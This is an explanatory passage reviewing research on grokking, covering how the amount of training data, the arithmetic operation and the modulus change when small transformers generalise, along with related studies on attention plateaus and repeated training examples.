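Ungrokking, the return to memorising on a smaller training set, is harder to explain with the feature-learning view, because a theory that only describes how features form gives no reason for a network to lose them. The theory of Pracher and colleagues suggests a reason. In their equations, features decay unless errors on the training questions keep renewing them. This renewal might become too weak with too few questions, but they did not test this.

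## How the operation, the modulus and the amount of data change the delay

A modular arithmetic task can be harder because the network is trained on fewer of the answers, the rule is more complicated, or the modulus is larger. Fewer answers and more complicated rules delay the jump, sometimes past every step limit that researchers have tried. A larger modulus often makes the jump come sooner, at least when the training fraction stays the same.

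All three explanations of the delay imply that more examples should shorten it. In the hidden-algorithm and weight-decay views, memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the general algorithm stays the same. However, the delay formula alone implies a slightly longer delay, because larger memorising weights take longer to shrink. In the feature-learning view, extra examples constrain the network's representation more tightly.

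The explanations differ more on how the operation affects the delay. If the delay is the time a hidden algorithm takes to form, a more complicated algorithm should take longer. If it is the time the weights take to shrink, it should depend on how much smaller the weights of the general solution are than those of the memorised one. If the network has to learn new features, the delay should depend on how badly its random starting features fit the answers.

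### Less data, later jump

Power and colleagues measured the effect of data most closely on a task without a modulus. Given two rearrangements of five objects, the network must find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so the full table has 14,400 questions. The researchers trained seven networks for each share of the table used as training data, with a limit of 500,000 steps. When the training data made up about 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point (144 questions) raised the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%.

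Each percentage point of data removed multiplies the number of steps by 1.4 to 1.5, so removing five points multiplies it by 5.4 to 7.6 (1.4⁵ to 1.5⁵). A network that needed 20,000 steps with 30% of the table would need roughly 110,000 to 150,000 with 25%. The increase is larger in epochs, 6.5 to 9.1 times, because an epoch on the smaller set has a sixth fewer steps. Memorisation took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout and tended to come earlier with less data, so nearly all the extra time falls between memorisation and generalisation.

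Power and colleagues saw a similar exponential increase in learning time on every task that their networks learned. If the time rises by a constant percentage for each percentage point of data removed, it never becomes infinite. If learning required a critical amount of data, that percentage would keep growing as the training fraction approached the critical amount. A range of five percentage points is too narrow to distinguish these two patterns.

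Nanda and colleagues covered a wider range, with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113:

| Training fraction | Training questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 1,277 and 2,554 | no generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 30% to 50% | 3,831 to 6,385 | grokking, later with less data |
| 60% and above | 7,661 or more | generalisation without a delay |

*Exploring Grokking* (Hu, Zhou and Yu, 2024), a small replication with p = 97, found a similar pattern. With 15% of the table as training data, the network made no progress in 25,000 epochs. With 30%, it memorised the training questions after about 200 steps and reached 100% held-out accuracy after about 9,100. When they ran the original two-layer code of Power and colleagues, held-out accuracy began to rise only with about 40% of the table, and the gap between the training and held-out curves nearly vanished at 75%. The minimum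 amount of data therefore depends on the network and its training settings as well as on the task.

### Different operations, same task

Some operations that look different are the same task to the network. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run through every number except zero:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a power of 2 | 2⁰ | 2¹ | 2² | 2³ |
| New name | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so multiplication modulo 5 becomes addition modulo 4 under the new names. For example, 4 × 3 = 12, which is 2 modulo 5. Under the new names this is 2 + 3 = 5, which is 1 modulo 4, and 1 is the new name of 2. Every prime has a number whose powers work this way. As Power and colleagues point out, multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo p is therefore the same task as addition modulo p − 1 for a network that receives only arbitrary symbols. The same holds for division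 and subtraction, and in their experiments division needed about as much data as subtraction.

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) took a transformer that had already grokked one operation modulo 97, froze part of it, and trained the rest on another operation. They had a different question in mind, but the results are relevant here. Freezing the embedding learned from addition made multiplication harder to learn. But when they froze everything between the embedding and the unembedding, a model trained on addition learned multiplication faster, and vice versa. We would expect this if both networks do the same calculation and differ only in the order in which they arrange the numbers around the circle.

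Their Fourier analysis is also consistent with this. Networks trained on multiplication used all frequencies about equally, while those trained on addition used only a few. A single wave that follows the order of the powers spreads evenly over every frequency when measured in ordinary numerical order, so the multiplication networks may use just as few frequencies when measured in the order of the powers.

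The long multiplication delay that Truong and colleagues measured at p = 97 is harder to reconcile with this equivalence. Multiplication also had about twice the delay of addition at p = 53 (4,280 steps against 2,086). Apart from zero, multiplication modulo p has the same structure as addition modulo p − 1, although they suggest that multiplication tables have a richer structure. At p = 97, zero adds 193 questions, about 2% of the table, all with the answer 0. It isn't obvious why so few questions would more than triple the delay. The factors of 96 might also matter, since 97 is prime. Training on multiplication without zero and on addition modulo 96 would show whether either is the cause.

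Power and colleagues found that symmetric operations, in which the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, tended to need less data than close relatives in which it does. For example, a + b and a² + b² tended to need less than a − b. They note that a transformer can learn a symmetric operation by ignoring position. With 30% of the table for training, a network that ignores order has seen about 51% of the pairs in one order or the other (1 − 0.7²). The advantage depends partly on the architecture. If the second number had its own set of symbols, renaming each b as −b would turn subtraction into addition, and the two would be equally hard.

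Symmetry can also look like progress. Furuta and colleagues report the best held-out accuracy for a² + ab + b², a symmetric operation, at training fractions where their networks failed to grok it:

| Training fraction | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best held-out accuracy | 34% | 47% | 56% | 65% | 74% |

These figures are only slightly above what a network would get by memorising the training set and ignoring the order of the two numbers. At a training fraction of 30%, about 30% of the held-out questions appear in the training set with the numbers swapped. An accuracy of 74% in this case is therefore little evidence that the network has found the rule.

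### Polynomials that networks failed to learn

Power and colleagues' networks did not generalise on a³ + ab² + b modulo 97 at any training fraction up to 95%. They only memorised the training set, as they would have with random answers. Furuta and colleagues tested many more polynomials with a one-layer transformer, using three seeds per polynomial and a limit of 300,000 steps.

| Operation modulo 97 | Smallest training fraction with grokking |
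|---|---|
| a + b, a − b, ab, ab + a + b, a² + b², (a + b)², (a + b)³ | 30%, the lowest in the comparison |
| 2a − b, a² − b | 40% |
| 2a + b, ab + b, (a − b)³ | 50% |
| (a − b)⁴ | 70% |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% |
| a³ + ab | 90% |
| a² + ab + b² + a | none (67% accuracy at a fraction of 90%) |
| a³ + ab² + b | none (18% accuracy at a fraction of 90%) |

By this measure, (a + b)³ is as easy as a + b, so high powers are clearly not the obstacle. Furuta and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a polynomial factorises into sums or differences of a and b. That is close, but modulo 97 even a² + ab + b² factorises, into (a − 35b)(a − 61b). A better description may be that the easy operations need only one addition or one multiplication, with a lookup before or after it. A network can compute a² + b² by storing each number as its square and adding, and (a + b)³ by adding and then looking up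 the cube. Even ab + a + b needs only one multiplication, because it equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. By contrast, (a − 35b)(a − 61b) needs two different sums and then a product, and a³ + ab, which equals a(a² + b), needs a sum and then a product.

This favours the view that the delay depends on how hard the general algorithm is to assemble, although the description doesn't explain every row. The operation 2a + b needs only one addition, yet the network needed half the table as training data to learn it. The network has to store a number differently depending on whether it comes first or second, but both positions share an embedding. When Furuta and colleagues supplied a frozen embedding from a network that had grokked addition, the new network grokked 2a + b at a training fraction of 30%. A network trained from scratch at that fraction had a held-out accuracy of 3.1%.

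That result also supports the feature-learning view, since good features removed the obstacle. The features don't have to be in the embedding, however, because addition, subtraction and multiplication all grokked with frozen random embeddings. The wrong features can also do harm, as a³ + ab failed at every training fraction with the embedding from addition. Training on related operations helped in some cases. For example, a² + ab + b² generalised more readily when the network trained on it alongside a² + b² and (a + b)².

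"Never learned" here means not learned within 100,000 steps for Power and colleagues, or 300,000 for Furuta and colleagues. Longer runs have succeeded before where shorter ones failed. Results near the boundary also depend on the modulus, with no obvious pattern. At a training fraction of 90%, models grokked a³ + ab with p = 97 but not with p = 59 or p = 113.

### Powers and long sums

Later studies have moved to tasks with too many possible questions to write out as a table. The network trains on only a tiny share of those questions, and the pattern of memorising first and generalising later mostly disappears.

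Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer to compute a to the power b, modulo c. Both a and b went up to a million, and c ranged from 1 to 100 and was part of the input. The network learned different moduli at different times. It mastered eight of them, including 2, 4, 12 and 18, within the first 100 epochs. Accuracy on 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose together from about 20% to 100% between epochs 1,725 and 1,750.

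These are all the multiples of 23 up to 100, and the Chinese remainder theorem suggests why the network learned them together. The remainders modulo 23 and modulo 2 determine the remainder modulo 46, so a network that already handles 2 and then learns 23 has nearly everything it needs for 46. Africa and colleagues call this grokking-like, but they generated 300,000 examples for every epoch, so the late jump shows the network learning the task, with no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Drawing a and b so that small numbers came up more often raised final accuracy from 13% to 80%.

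The choice of training examples also matters for long sums. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) covers sums of 16 to 128 numbers. With 16 numbers and a modulus of 257, a standard transformer came within 0.5% of the modulus from the correct answer on 1.3% of questions, about what guessing would achieve. A modified loss and a training set with many sparse questions, in which most of the numbers are zero, made the task learnable. The networks then improved gradually and did not grok, which the paper attributes to their seeing only a 2.76 × 10⁻³¹ share of the possible data.

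That share is still about 100 million examples. In a two-number table, a training fraction a trillion trillion times larger would still amount to less than one example. The training fraction is therefore useful only for comparing tables of similar size, and the number and choice of examples can matter more. A later method in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) adds a second modulus to the training task and, in most settings, does at least as well with a tenth of the examples. With 100,000 examples of eight-number sums modulo 31, about one in 8.5 million of the possible questions, it reached 89.1% accuracy, while the baseline failed completely.

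### A larger modulus, a shorter delay

Truong and colleagues found that a larger modulus shortened the delay when they trained one-layer transformers on half the addition table, with weight decay 1 and seven seeds for each modulus. This may be surprising, because a larger modulus gives the network more numbers to arrange and more possible answers, and, by the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, requires slightly more frequencies.

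| Modulus | Training questions | Memorisation time (steps) | Generalisation time (steps) | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1,404 | 250 | 2,336 | 2,086 |
| 67 | 2,244 | 364 | 2,079 | 1,715 |
| 97 | 4,704 | 736 | 1,686 | 950 |
| 113 | 6,384 | 936 | 1,607 | 671 |
| 127 | 8,064 | 1,086 | 1,671 | 585 |

The delay fell by 1,501 steps, or 72%, between p = 53 and p = 127. The network generalised 665 steps sooner and memorised 836 steps later, so more than half of the fall comes from slower memorising. Generalisation time alone fell by 28%. In epochs the delay fell much further, from about 760 to 37, because an epoch at p = 127 has nearly six times as many steps.

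Truong and colleagues attribute the trend to the weight norm. As p rose, the squared norm at memorisation fell from 5,366 to 3,207 and the squared norm after generalisation rose from 188 to 428, so the weights had less far to shrink. The formula correctly predicts that the delay falls, but only by a factor of 1.7 (from about 1,680 steps to 1,000), compared with a measured factor of 3.6.

Oddly, memorising almost six times as many answers also took smaller weights. This may be partly because weight decay had acted for longer by the time the network finished memorising. In another set of runs, the one seed that memorised late, at step 1,200 instead of 800, also had a much lower norm at that point. The network may also have been partly generalising by the time it finished memorising, in which case it no longer had to store every answer separately.

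A larger p therefore both makes the table bigger and, at a fixed training fraction, supplies more examples, in proportion to p². Nanda and colleagues had the same problem when they trained on 30% of the table. At p = 53, their transformer never generalised with weight decay 1 and needed weight decay 5. At p = 113, it grokked with weight decay 1. At p = 401, it generalised immediately with all six strengths of weight decay they tried. They attributed this to the amount of data.

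### More examples or more ways to add?

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, argues that a larger modulus in itself shortens the delay. The paper defines an algorithmic core as a small set of directions in the network's internal activity that is enough to do the task, and the network fails without it. For addition with an odd modulus p, the core can use any of (p − 1)/2 frequencies, so a larger modulus gives the network more ways to add.

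Weight decay favors solutions that use many frequencies. Suppose the right answer needs a lead of 10 and each frequency contributes a lead equal to its weight. One frequency with weight 10 has a penalty of 10² = 100, while ten frequencies with weight 1 have a total penalty of 10. Schiffman observed this spreading in transformers trained on addition modulo 53. When training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When he switched weight decay off after the jump, the core stayed compact.

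To get a delay from this, Schiffman tracks the lead m that the general algorithm gives the right answer. Weight decay shrinks the lead, while the updates that keep the training answers correct add to it. He assumes that these updates are proportional to the weight decay λ and that every frequency contributes, which makes their total proportional to p:

dm/dt = λ(κp − m),

where κ is a constant. Starting from zero, the lead rises towards κp as m = κp(1 − e^(−λt)). The network generalises when the lead reaches a fixed threshold. With a larger modulus, the threshold is a smaller share of the final lead, so the network gets there sooner. Solving for the time gives

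delay = −Ω ln(1 − p_crit / p).

Ω sets the timescale and is inversely proportional to the weight decay and the learning rate. When p is below p_crit, the lead never reaches the threshold. When p is far above p_crit, doubling p roughly halves the delay.

Schiffman fitted the two constants to two-layer transformers with seven moduli from 31 to 101, using half the table, full-batch training and 12 seeds for each modulus. With Ω ≈ 3,800 steps and p_crit ≈ 21, the law accounted for 99.5% of the variance. It predicts delays of about 4,300 steps at p = 31 and 890 at p = 101. Networks with p = 11, 13 and 17 had not generalised after 50,000 steps, as the law predicts. For one-layer transformers, the fitted values were Ω = 2,767 and p_crit = 23.1.

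The runs of Truong and colleagues offer an independent check on the law. They also trained one-layer transformers on half the table, with the same learning rate and weight decay, but used minibatches. With Schiffman's one-layer constants, the law predicts a delay of 1,584 steps at p = 53 (2,086 measured), 753 at p = 97 (950 measured) and 556 at p = 127 (585 measured). Across all seven of their moduli, the predictions are between 5% and 37% too short, which is fairly good for constants fitted to other networks.

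A good fit doesn't separate the modulus from the number of examples, because both rose together in these runs too. Schiffman therefore kept the modulus at 31 and increased the number of examples in two ways, with three seeds for each setting:

- **Copies.** One network learned two, three or four separate copies of addition modulo 31, each with its own symbols. Every copy added 480 training questions and had to be learned afresh.
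- **Renamed numbers.** Each number had two or three interchangeable names, which multiplied the number of training questions by four or nine without adding any new arithmetic. All versions of a question went into the same set, so no held-out question was a renamed training question.

Neither change shortened the delay greatly, as both should have if the number of examples set it. With renamed numbers, the delay was about 3,600 to 3,900 steps, only 10 to 16% below the value for p = 31. With three names per number, the network had about as many training questions as it would at p = 93, where the law gives roughly 970 steps. With copies, the delay was 18 to 34% above the value for p = 31.

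The tests rule out the claim that more training questions of any kind shorten the delay, but new information could still be the cause. Renaming adds no facts about any number, and a second copy adds no facts about the numbers in the first. When p rises at a fixed training fraction, each number appears in more distinct questions, about 53 at p = 53 and 127 at p = 127. According to the feature-learning view, this should help, because each question constrains where the number belongs.

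Another problem is the assumption that every frequency contributes. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks usually grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and Schiffman's own networks reached their maximum number of frequencies long after the jump. If the network uses only a few frequencies when it generalises, the push towards generalising should grow much more slowly than p. The law also has no term for the training fraction, which can change the time severalfold even when the modulus is fixed.

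Nanda and colleagues' runs at p = 401 show what happens when the modulus grows but the data doesn't keep up:

| Modulus | Training fraction | Training questions | Distinct questions per number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 20% | 2,554 | 45 | no generalisation |
| 113 | 30% | 3,831 | 68 | grokking |
| 401 | 10% | 16,080 | 80 | no generalisation |
| 401 | 20% | 32,160 | 160 | immediate generalisation |

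With p = 401, 16,080 questions were too few to produce the jump within the training time, although fewer than a quarter as many had been enough with p = 113. The failed run also had more questions per number. The larger modulus was therefore harder to learn at a similar amount of data.

Mohamadi and colleagues' result that about p^(5/3) questions are enough would reconcile these findings. It gives 2,641 questions for p = 113 and 21,806 for p = 401, each between the largest training set that failed and the smallest that succeeded. The match is partly luck, because the theorem leaves a constant open and concerns a simpler network. The scaling is more useful than the exact figures. It implies that the data the network needs grows more slowly than the table, so a fixed share of a larger table exceeds the minimum by a wider margin.

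A larger modulus delays the jump when the number of examples is fixed, but shortens the delay when the training fraction is fixed. Schiffman and Truong et al. both held the fraction at 50%, which is why larger tables look easier in their results.

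## Learning times for eight tasks at three difficulty levels

Most comparisons of difficulty use a separate network for each task. Billa instead trained each network on eight tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty, so all 24 combinations shared the same weights and training schedule. He used six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters (weights). He mainly wanted to find signals inside the network that predict new skills, but the runs also produced a large table of learning times.

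| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Acquisition steps, all levels and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy digits | 3 | 5 | 8 | 300 to 800 |
| Reverse digits | 3 | 5 | 8 | 400 to 700 |
| Compare two numbers | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 100 to 1,100 |
| Parity: is the number of 1s odd or even? | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 300 to 3,700 |
| Sort digits | 3 | 5 | 8 | 300 to 1,800 |
| Addition | 1 + 1 digit | 2 + 2 digits | 3 + 3 digits | 800 to 13,000 |
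| Remainder modulo p | p = 2, 3, 5, 7 | p = 7, 11, 13 | p = 13, 17, 19, 23 | 900 to 16,000 |
| Multiplication | 1 × 1 digit | 1 × 2 digits | 2 × 2 digits | 400 to 56,000, or not reached |

In the modular task here, the network receives a single number between 0 and 10p, together with the modulus p, and has to give the remainder rather than add two numbers modulo p. For 147 and 23 the answer is 9, because 147 is 9 more than 6 × 23. The network reads numbers digit by digit, so its input shows that 147 and 157 end in the same digit. The grokking experiments use arbitrary symbols, which don't show such similarities.

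Each training step used 64 newly generated examples, spread at random over the 24 combinations, so each combination received fewer than three on average. At every checkpoint, Billa tested the network on a fixed set of 1,000 questions per combination. As before, acquisition means at least 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row.

### Learning times for the three hardest tasks

| Task and level | 405,000 parameters | 1.8 million | 7.4 million | 25 million | 85 million | 151 million |
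|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, level 1 | 3,200 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Modular, level 2 | 6,500 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| Modular, level 3 | 16,000 | 9,100 | 8,100 | 6,200 | 6,000 | 5,800 |
| Addition, level 1 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Addition, level 2 | 5,700 | 3,100 | 3,900 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
| Addition, level 3 | 7,500 | 10,500 | 6,900 | 11,500 | 7,900 | 13,000 |
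| Multiplication, level 1 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| Multiplication, level 2 | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |
| Multiplication, level 3 | – | 54,000 | 56,000 | 43,500 | 43,000 | – |

Every model takes longer to learn the higher difficulty levels, and larger models learn the modular task sooner. At level 3, the smallest model learned it in 16,000 steps and the largest in 5,800. Most of that reduction comes from the first increase in size, from 405,000 to 1.8 million parameters.

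Three-digit addition does not follow this pattern. The largest model learned it slowest, and the other models' times go up and down with no trend. The order in which the tasks are learned therefore depends on the model. The smallest model learned three-digit addition long before the level 3 modular task, while the largest learned it long after.

The four models that learned to multiply two-digit numbers each took at least 43,000 steps. The dash for the smallest model means that it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. The dash for the largest means that Billa stopped training it after 18,000 steps, long before any other model had learned the task.

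He repeated the training with three seeds and reports that the point at which models learned the harder tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps. Many differences between neighbouring models are smaller than that. The three larger models also trained with a third of the peak learning rate of the three smaller ones, so the models differed in more than size.

The entry for three-digit addition in the smallest model is especially uncertain. The main table gives 7,500 steps, but another table in the same paper gives 19,500 for what should be the same setting. The second figure is the baseline for an experiment in which Billa froze one of the model's two layers for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed learning to step 33,500, while freezing the input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed learning.

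The two baselines probably come from different runs. If so, chance alone can change the learning time for three-digit addition by a factor of 2.6, which is more than the range across the six models in the main table. That row would then be too noisy to show how model size affects learning time.

### What guessing can achieve

How much passing a 50% threshold shows about learning depends on the task. On the parity task, a network that always answers "odd" is right about half the time. Its score on a fixed set of 1,000 questions might be 49% or 51%, and at 51% it would pass at every checkpoint without having learned anything about parity.

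The comparison task has the same weakness, and the results suggest that it matters. With three-digit numbers, always answering "less" is right almost 50% of the time. Two models passed the threshold on this level at step 100, the first checkpoint after the start of training, when the learning rate was still a small fraction of its peak. Models mostly passed the one-digit level later, although it is easier. Two random digits are equal a tenth of the time, so always answering "less" is right only 45% of the time, which is too low to pass the threshold.

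On the modular task, random guessing gives the right remainder about 29% of the time at level 1, 10% at level 2 and 6% at level 3. These rates are all below the threshold, but level 1 has a shortcut, because a number's last digit determines its remainder modulo 2 and 5. A network that learned only this and guessed at random for the other two moduli, 3 and 7, would score about 62%, so it could pass level 1.

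The first version of the study, *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, counted a task as learned at only 10% accuracy, because Billa assumed that guessing would be right less than 1% of the time on every task. By that standard, the smallest model learned level 1 of the modular task at step 200, compared with step 3,200 under the 50% threshold. Billa also recorded the probability the network gave to correct answers, which rose earlier than accuracy.

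### Memorising is a possible explanation

The new examples generated at each step can repeat earlier questions because there are few possible questions. For modulus 2, the inputs run from 0 to 20, so there are only 21 questions. Across all moduli, there are 174 questions at level 1, 313 at level 2 and 724 at level 3. Billa did not hold any of them back for testing. The 1,000 test questions at level 1 must therefore include many duplicates, and nearly all of them will also have appeared in training.

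Billa does not report how often each question had appeared when a model learned the task, but his settings allow an estimate. Each step used 64 examples spread across 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, so each combination received about 2.7 examples per step.

| Estimates for the modular task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct questions | 174 | 313 | 724 |
| Examples seen by the smallest model at acquisition | 8,500 | 17,300 | 42,700 |
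| Average appearances per question, smallest model | 49 | 55 | 59 |
| Average appearances per question, largest model | 14 | 30 | 21 |

In the smallest model, the acquisition step is five times as late at level 3 as at level 1, but each question has appeared only 20% more often by then. Level 3 may therefore take longer mainly because it has more questions, each of which must appear about 50 or 60 times. A network that memorised the answers one by one would behave this way. In the four middle-sized models, too, the number of appearances per question varies by no more than a factor of about 1.5 between levels.

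This does not prove that the networks memorised. A network learning a rule might also need more examples for larger moduli, and the numbers of appearances are averages. If each modulus was equally common, individual questions with small moduli appeared more often than those with large ones. Some questions also belong to two levels, since modulus 7 is in both level 1 and level 2. Testing the networks on inputs they had never trained on would show whether they had memorised.

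Memorisation can't explain how the smallest model learned three-digit addition. There are about 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and by step 7,500 the model had seen at most 20,000 of them, or 2.5%. It must have learned something general to get half of the test questions right. Two-digit multiplication is an intermediate case, with about 8,100 pairs, each of which the 85-million-parameter model had seen about 14 times by step 43,000. The table thus mixes tasks that a network could memorise with tasks that it could not, so the acquisition steps are hard to read as a single scale of difficulty.

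### Why learning is abrupt even on new examples

All three explanations of grokking start with a network that has memorised its training set. But long plateaus and sudden jumps also occur when every example is new, as in Barak and colleagues' sparse parity runs. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) attributes such jumps in transformers to attention, which has to learn which earlier tokens to use.

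Gopalani and Hu's main task is a moving sum modulo 17. The input is a list of 16 numbers, and the network must repeat the first number, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair. For a list that starts 3, 9, 15, the output starts 3, 12, 7, since 9 + 15 is 7 more than 17. There are about 18 billion billion possible lists, so repeats are extremely unlikely. They trained a one-layer transformer on 256 new lists per step, without weight decay.

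The loss fell briefly, stayed almost level and then dropped suddenly. During the flat stretch, the network could already copy the first number but mostly failed at the sums. It tended to repeat the same number, and its internal representations of different positions became nearly identical. The loss curve for multi-digit addition was similar, and the network first learned only the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1.

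The network was still making progress during the plateau, when the loss was barely falling. To compute the third output, for example, the network has to attend to the second and third inputs. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on the correct inputs rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, during this plateau.

They then tested whether attention caused the delay. Multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it much longer. In another test, they gave a new network the embeddings and attention weights of a fully trained one and trained only the rest, and it learned quickly with no real plateau. Giving it the trained MLP or embeddings without the attention weights made little difference. These results are strong evidence that attention was the bottleneck in this task.

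Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention itself is slow to learn. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer an answer for a simplified model. Its input is a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the correct output depends only on the last token. The model has to learn two things: how to turn that token into the answer, and that it should ignore the others. Let w stand for its progress on the first and s for the lead of the last token's attention score over the rest. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

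dw/dt = (1 + s)/τ and ds/dt = w/τ, where τ = T√d.

At first only w can grow, because s grows at a rate proportional to w, which starts at zero. Attending to the right token doesn't help until the model can use it. The model also learns w slowly at first, because the relevant token starts with only 1/T of the attention. The solution is w = sinh(t/τ) and s = cosh(t/τ) − 1. At t = 0.1τ, w has reached 0.1 but s only 0.005. By t = τ they are 1.18 and 0.54, and each is speeding up the other. Barak and colleagues' idealised network accelerates for a similar reason.

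The formula predicts that the plateau roughly doubles in length when the sequence length T doubles or when d quadruples. Simulations of the simplified model agreed closely. In ordinary two-layer transformers trained with Adam, the plateau also grew with T and d, but with different exponents, about 0.8 for T and 1.3 for d.

Other experiments support the same explanation. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each the parity of a different set of three input bits. The overall loss fell in sudden steps, each occurring when the network learned which inputs one of the output bits depended on. The order and timing of the steps varied with the seed. When Baherwani and colleagues built the correct pattern into the attention scores, the network learned smoothly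 and almost at once. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports that attention patterns appeared one after another, both in training on 9,000 fixed examples and when every batch was new.

The jumps in Billa's networks may have a similar cause, since long addition and multiplication require attention to particular digits. He did not measure whether attention was the bottleneck, but he trained a simple classifier to predict each symbol of the answer from the networks' internal activity. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model learned to copy five digits, the classifier predicted 81% of the symbols correctly, though the network got none of the test questions completely right. This suggests hidden progress, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts single symbols and the other whole answers. The modular results are less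 informative because the flat stretch was already over by that checkpoint, with accuracy between 46% and 50%.

### When repeating examples helps

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found that training on new examples at every step can be worse than using the same examples many times, even though a network can't overfit to examples it never sees again. One of their tasks was to multiply two numbers between 1 and a million, modulo 67. They trained transformers with 35 million parameters on 600 million examples each and varied how many of these were distinct.

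| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Models reaching 50% accuracy | Models reaching 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 120 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| New every time | 1 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

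When every training example was new, the networks learned only to answer 0, which is right about 3% of the time. With 10 million distinct examples or fewer, they overfitted. They learned the task only when the number of distinct examples was in between, and their accuracy rose in sudden steps, with plateaus at about 51% and 99%. This pattern depends partly on when training stops. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 models with 100 million distinct examples reached 99% accuracy, but none of the models trained on only new examples did.

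This is consistent with the finding that a smaller training fraction delays grokking. In the small tables used to study grokking, training repeats each question hundreds or thousands of times, so the number of distinct questions is the limiting factor. Here there are a trillion possible pairs, and training can easily repeat too few of them. Charton and Kempe also point out that their networks show no delay between fitting the training examples and generalising.

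Training worked best with a mixture of repeated and new examples. A quarter of the training examples came from a fixed set of 2.5 million, each of which the network saw about 60 times, and the rest were new. Of 26 models trained this way, 58% reached 99% accuracy. Charton and Kempe picked the repeated examples at random. Choosing them more carefully brought little or no benefit in a related task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The networks failed to learn when each minibatch contained only repeated examples or only new ones.

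*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeating a small sample of random examples helps because it lets the layers of a network grow at suitable relative speeds. In a two-layer network, the gradient on the first layer is proportional to the weights in the second. If those weights start very small, the first layer learns its features slowly until something makes the second layer grow.

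Chance correlations in a small dataset can increase the initial gradient on the second layer. Liu and colleagues analyse this for sparse parity with two relevant inputs out of d. The gradient is roughly 1/d over all possible examples, but roughly 1/√N in a random sample of N examples, which is larger when N is less than d². With d = 100 and N = 1,000, it is about 0.03 instead of 0.01. Reusing the same sample pushes the second layer in the same direction each time, whereas the chance pushes from new samples tend to cancel out.

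If this is right, the repeated examples don't need correct answers. Liu and colleagues trained networks first on a small set with random labels and then on the real task. For sparse parity, this sped up learning about as much as starting with a small, correctly labelled set did. It also helped a transformer learn modular addition. Random labels contain no information about the task, so the benefit can't come from memorising useful answers. In simple networks on sparse parity, suitable starting sizes for each layer removed the advantage of the small dataset, which also supports their explanation.

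Training on fewer examples can save a lot of computation. On parity of 6 out of 20 inputs, a network trained on all 1,048,576 possible examples in every step needed more than 2,000 steps. One trained on 16,384 of them needed 1,500, and each of its steps took much less computation. For modular addition, Liu and colleagues started with a small set and enlarged it in four phases, so that the network would learn quickly at first and still generalise well.

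Zucchet and colleagues found another way that repetition can shorten a plateau. In their simplified model, they replaced the relevant token with one fixed token in a share q of the examples. The model quickly learns what to do with that token, which increases its attention to the right position and so helps it learn all the other tokens. The plateau shortens by a factor of about √(q²d + (1 − q)²). For d = 64, the factor is about 4 when q is one half, but only 1.2 when q is a tenth. The advantage is temporary because the model later learns the rarer cases more slowly. More realistic networks can also overfit to the repeated token.

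These results mean that the number of distinct questions could affect the timings in Billa's table even if the networks did not memorise. The smallest model had seen each question about 50 times when it learned the modular task, but had seen hardly any question twice when it learned three-digit addition.

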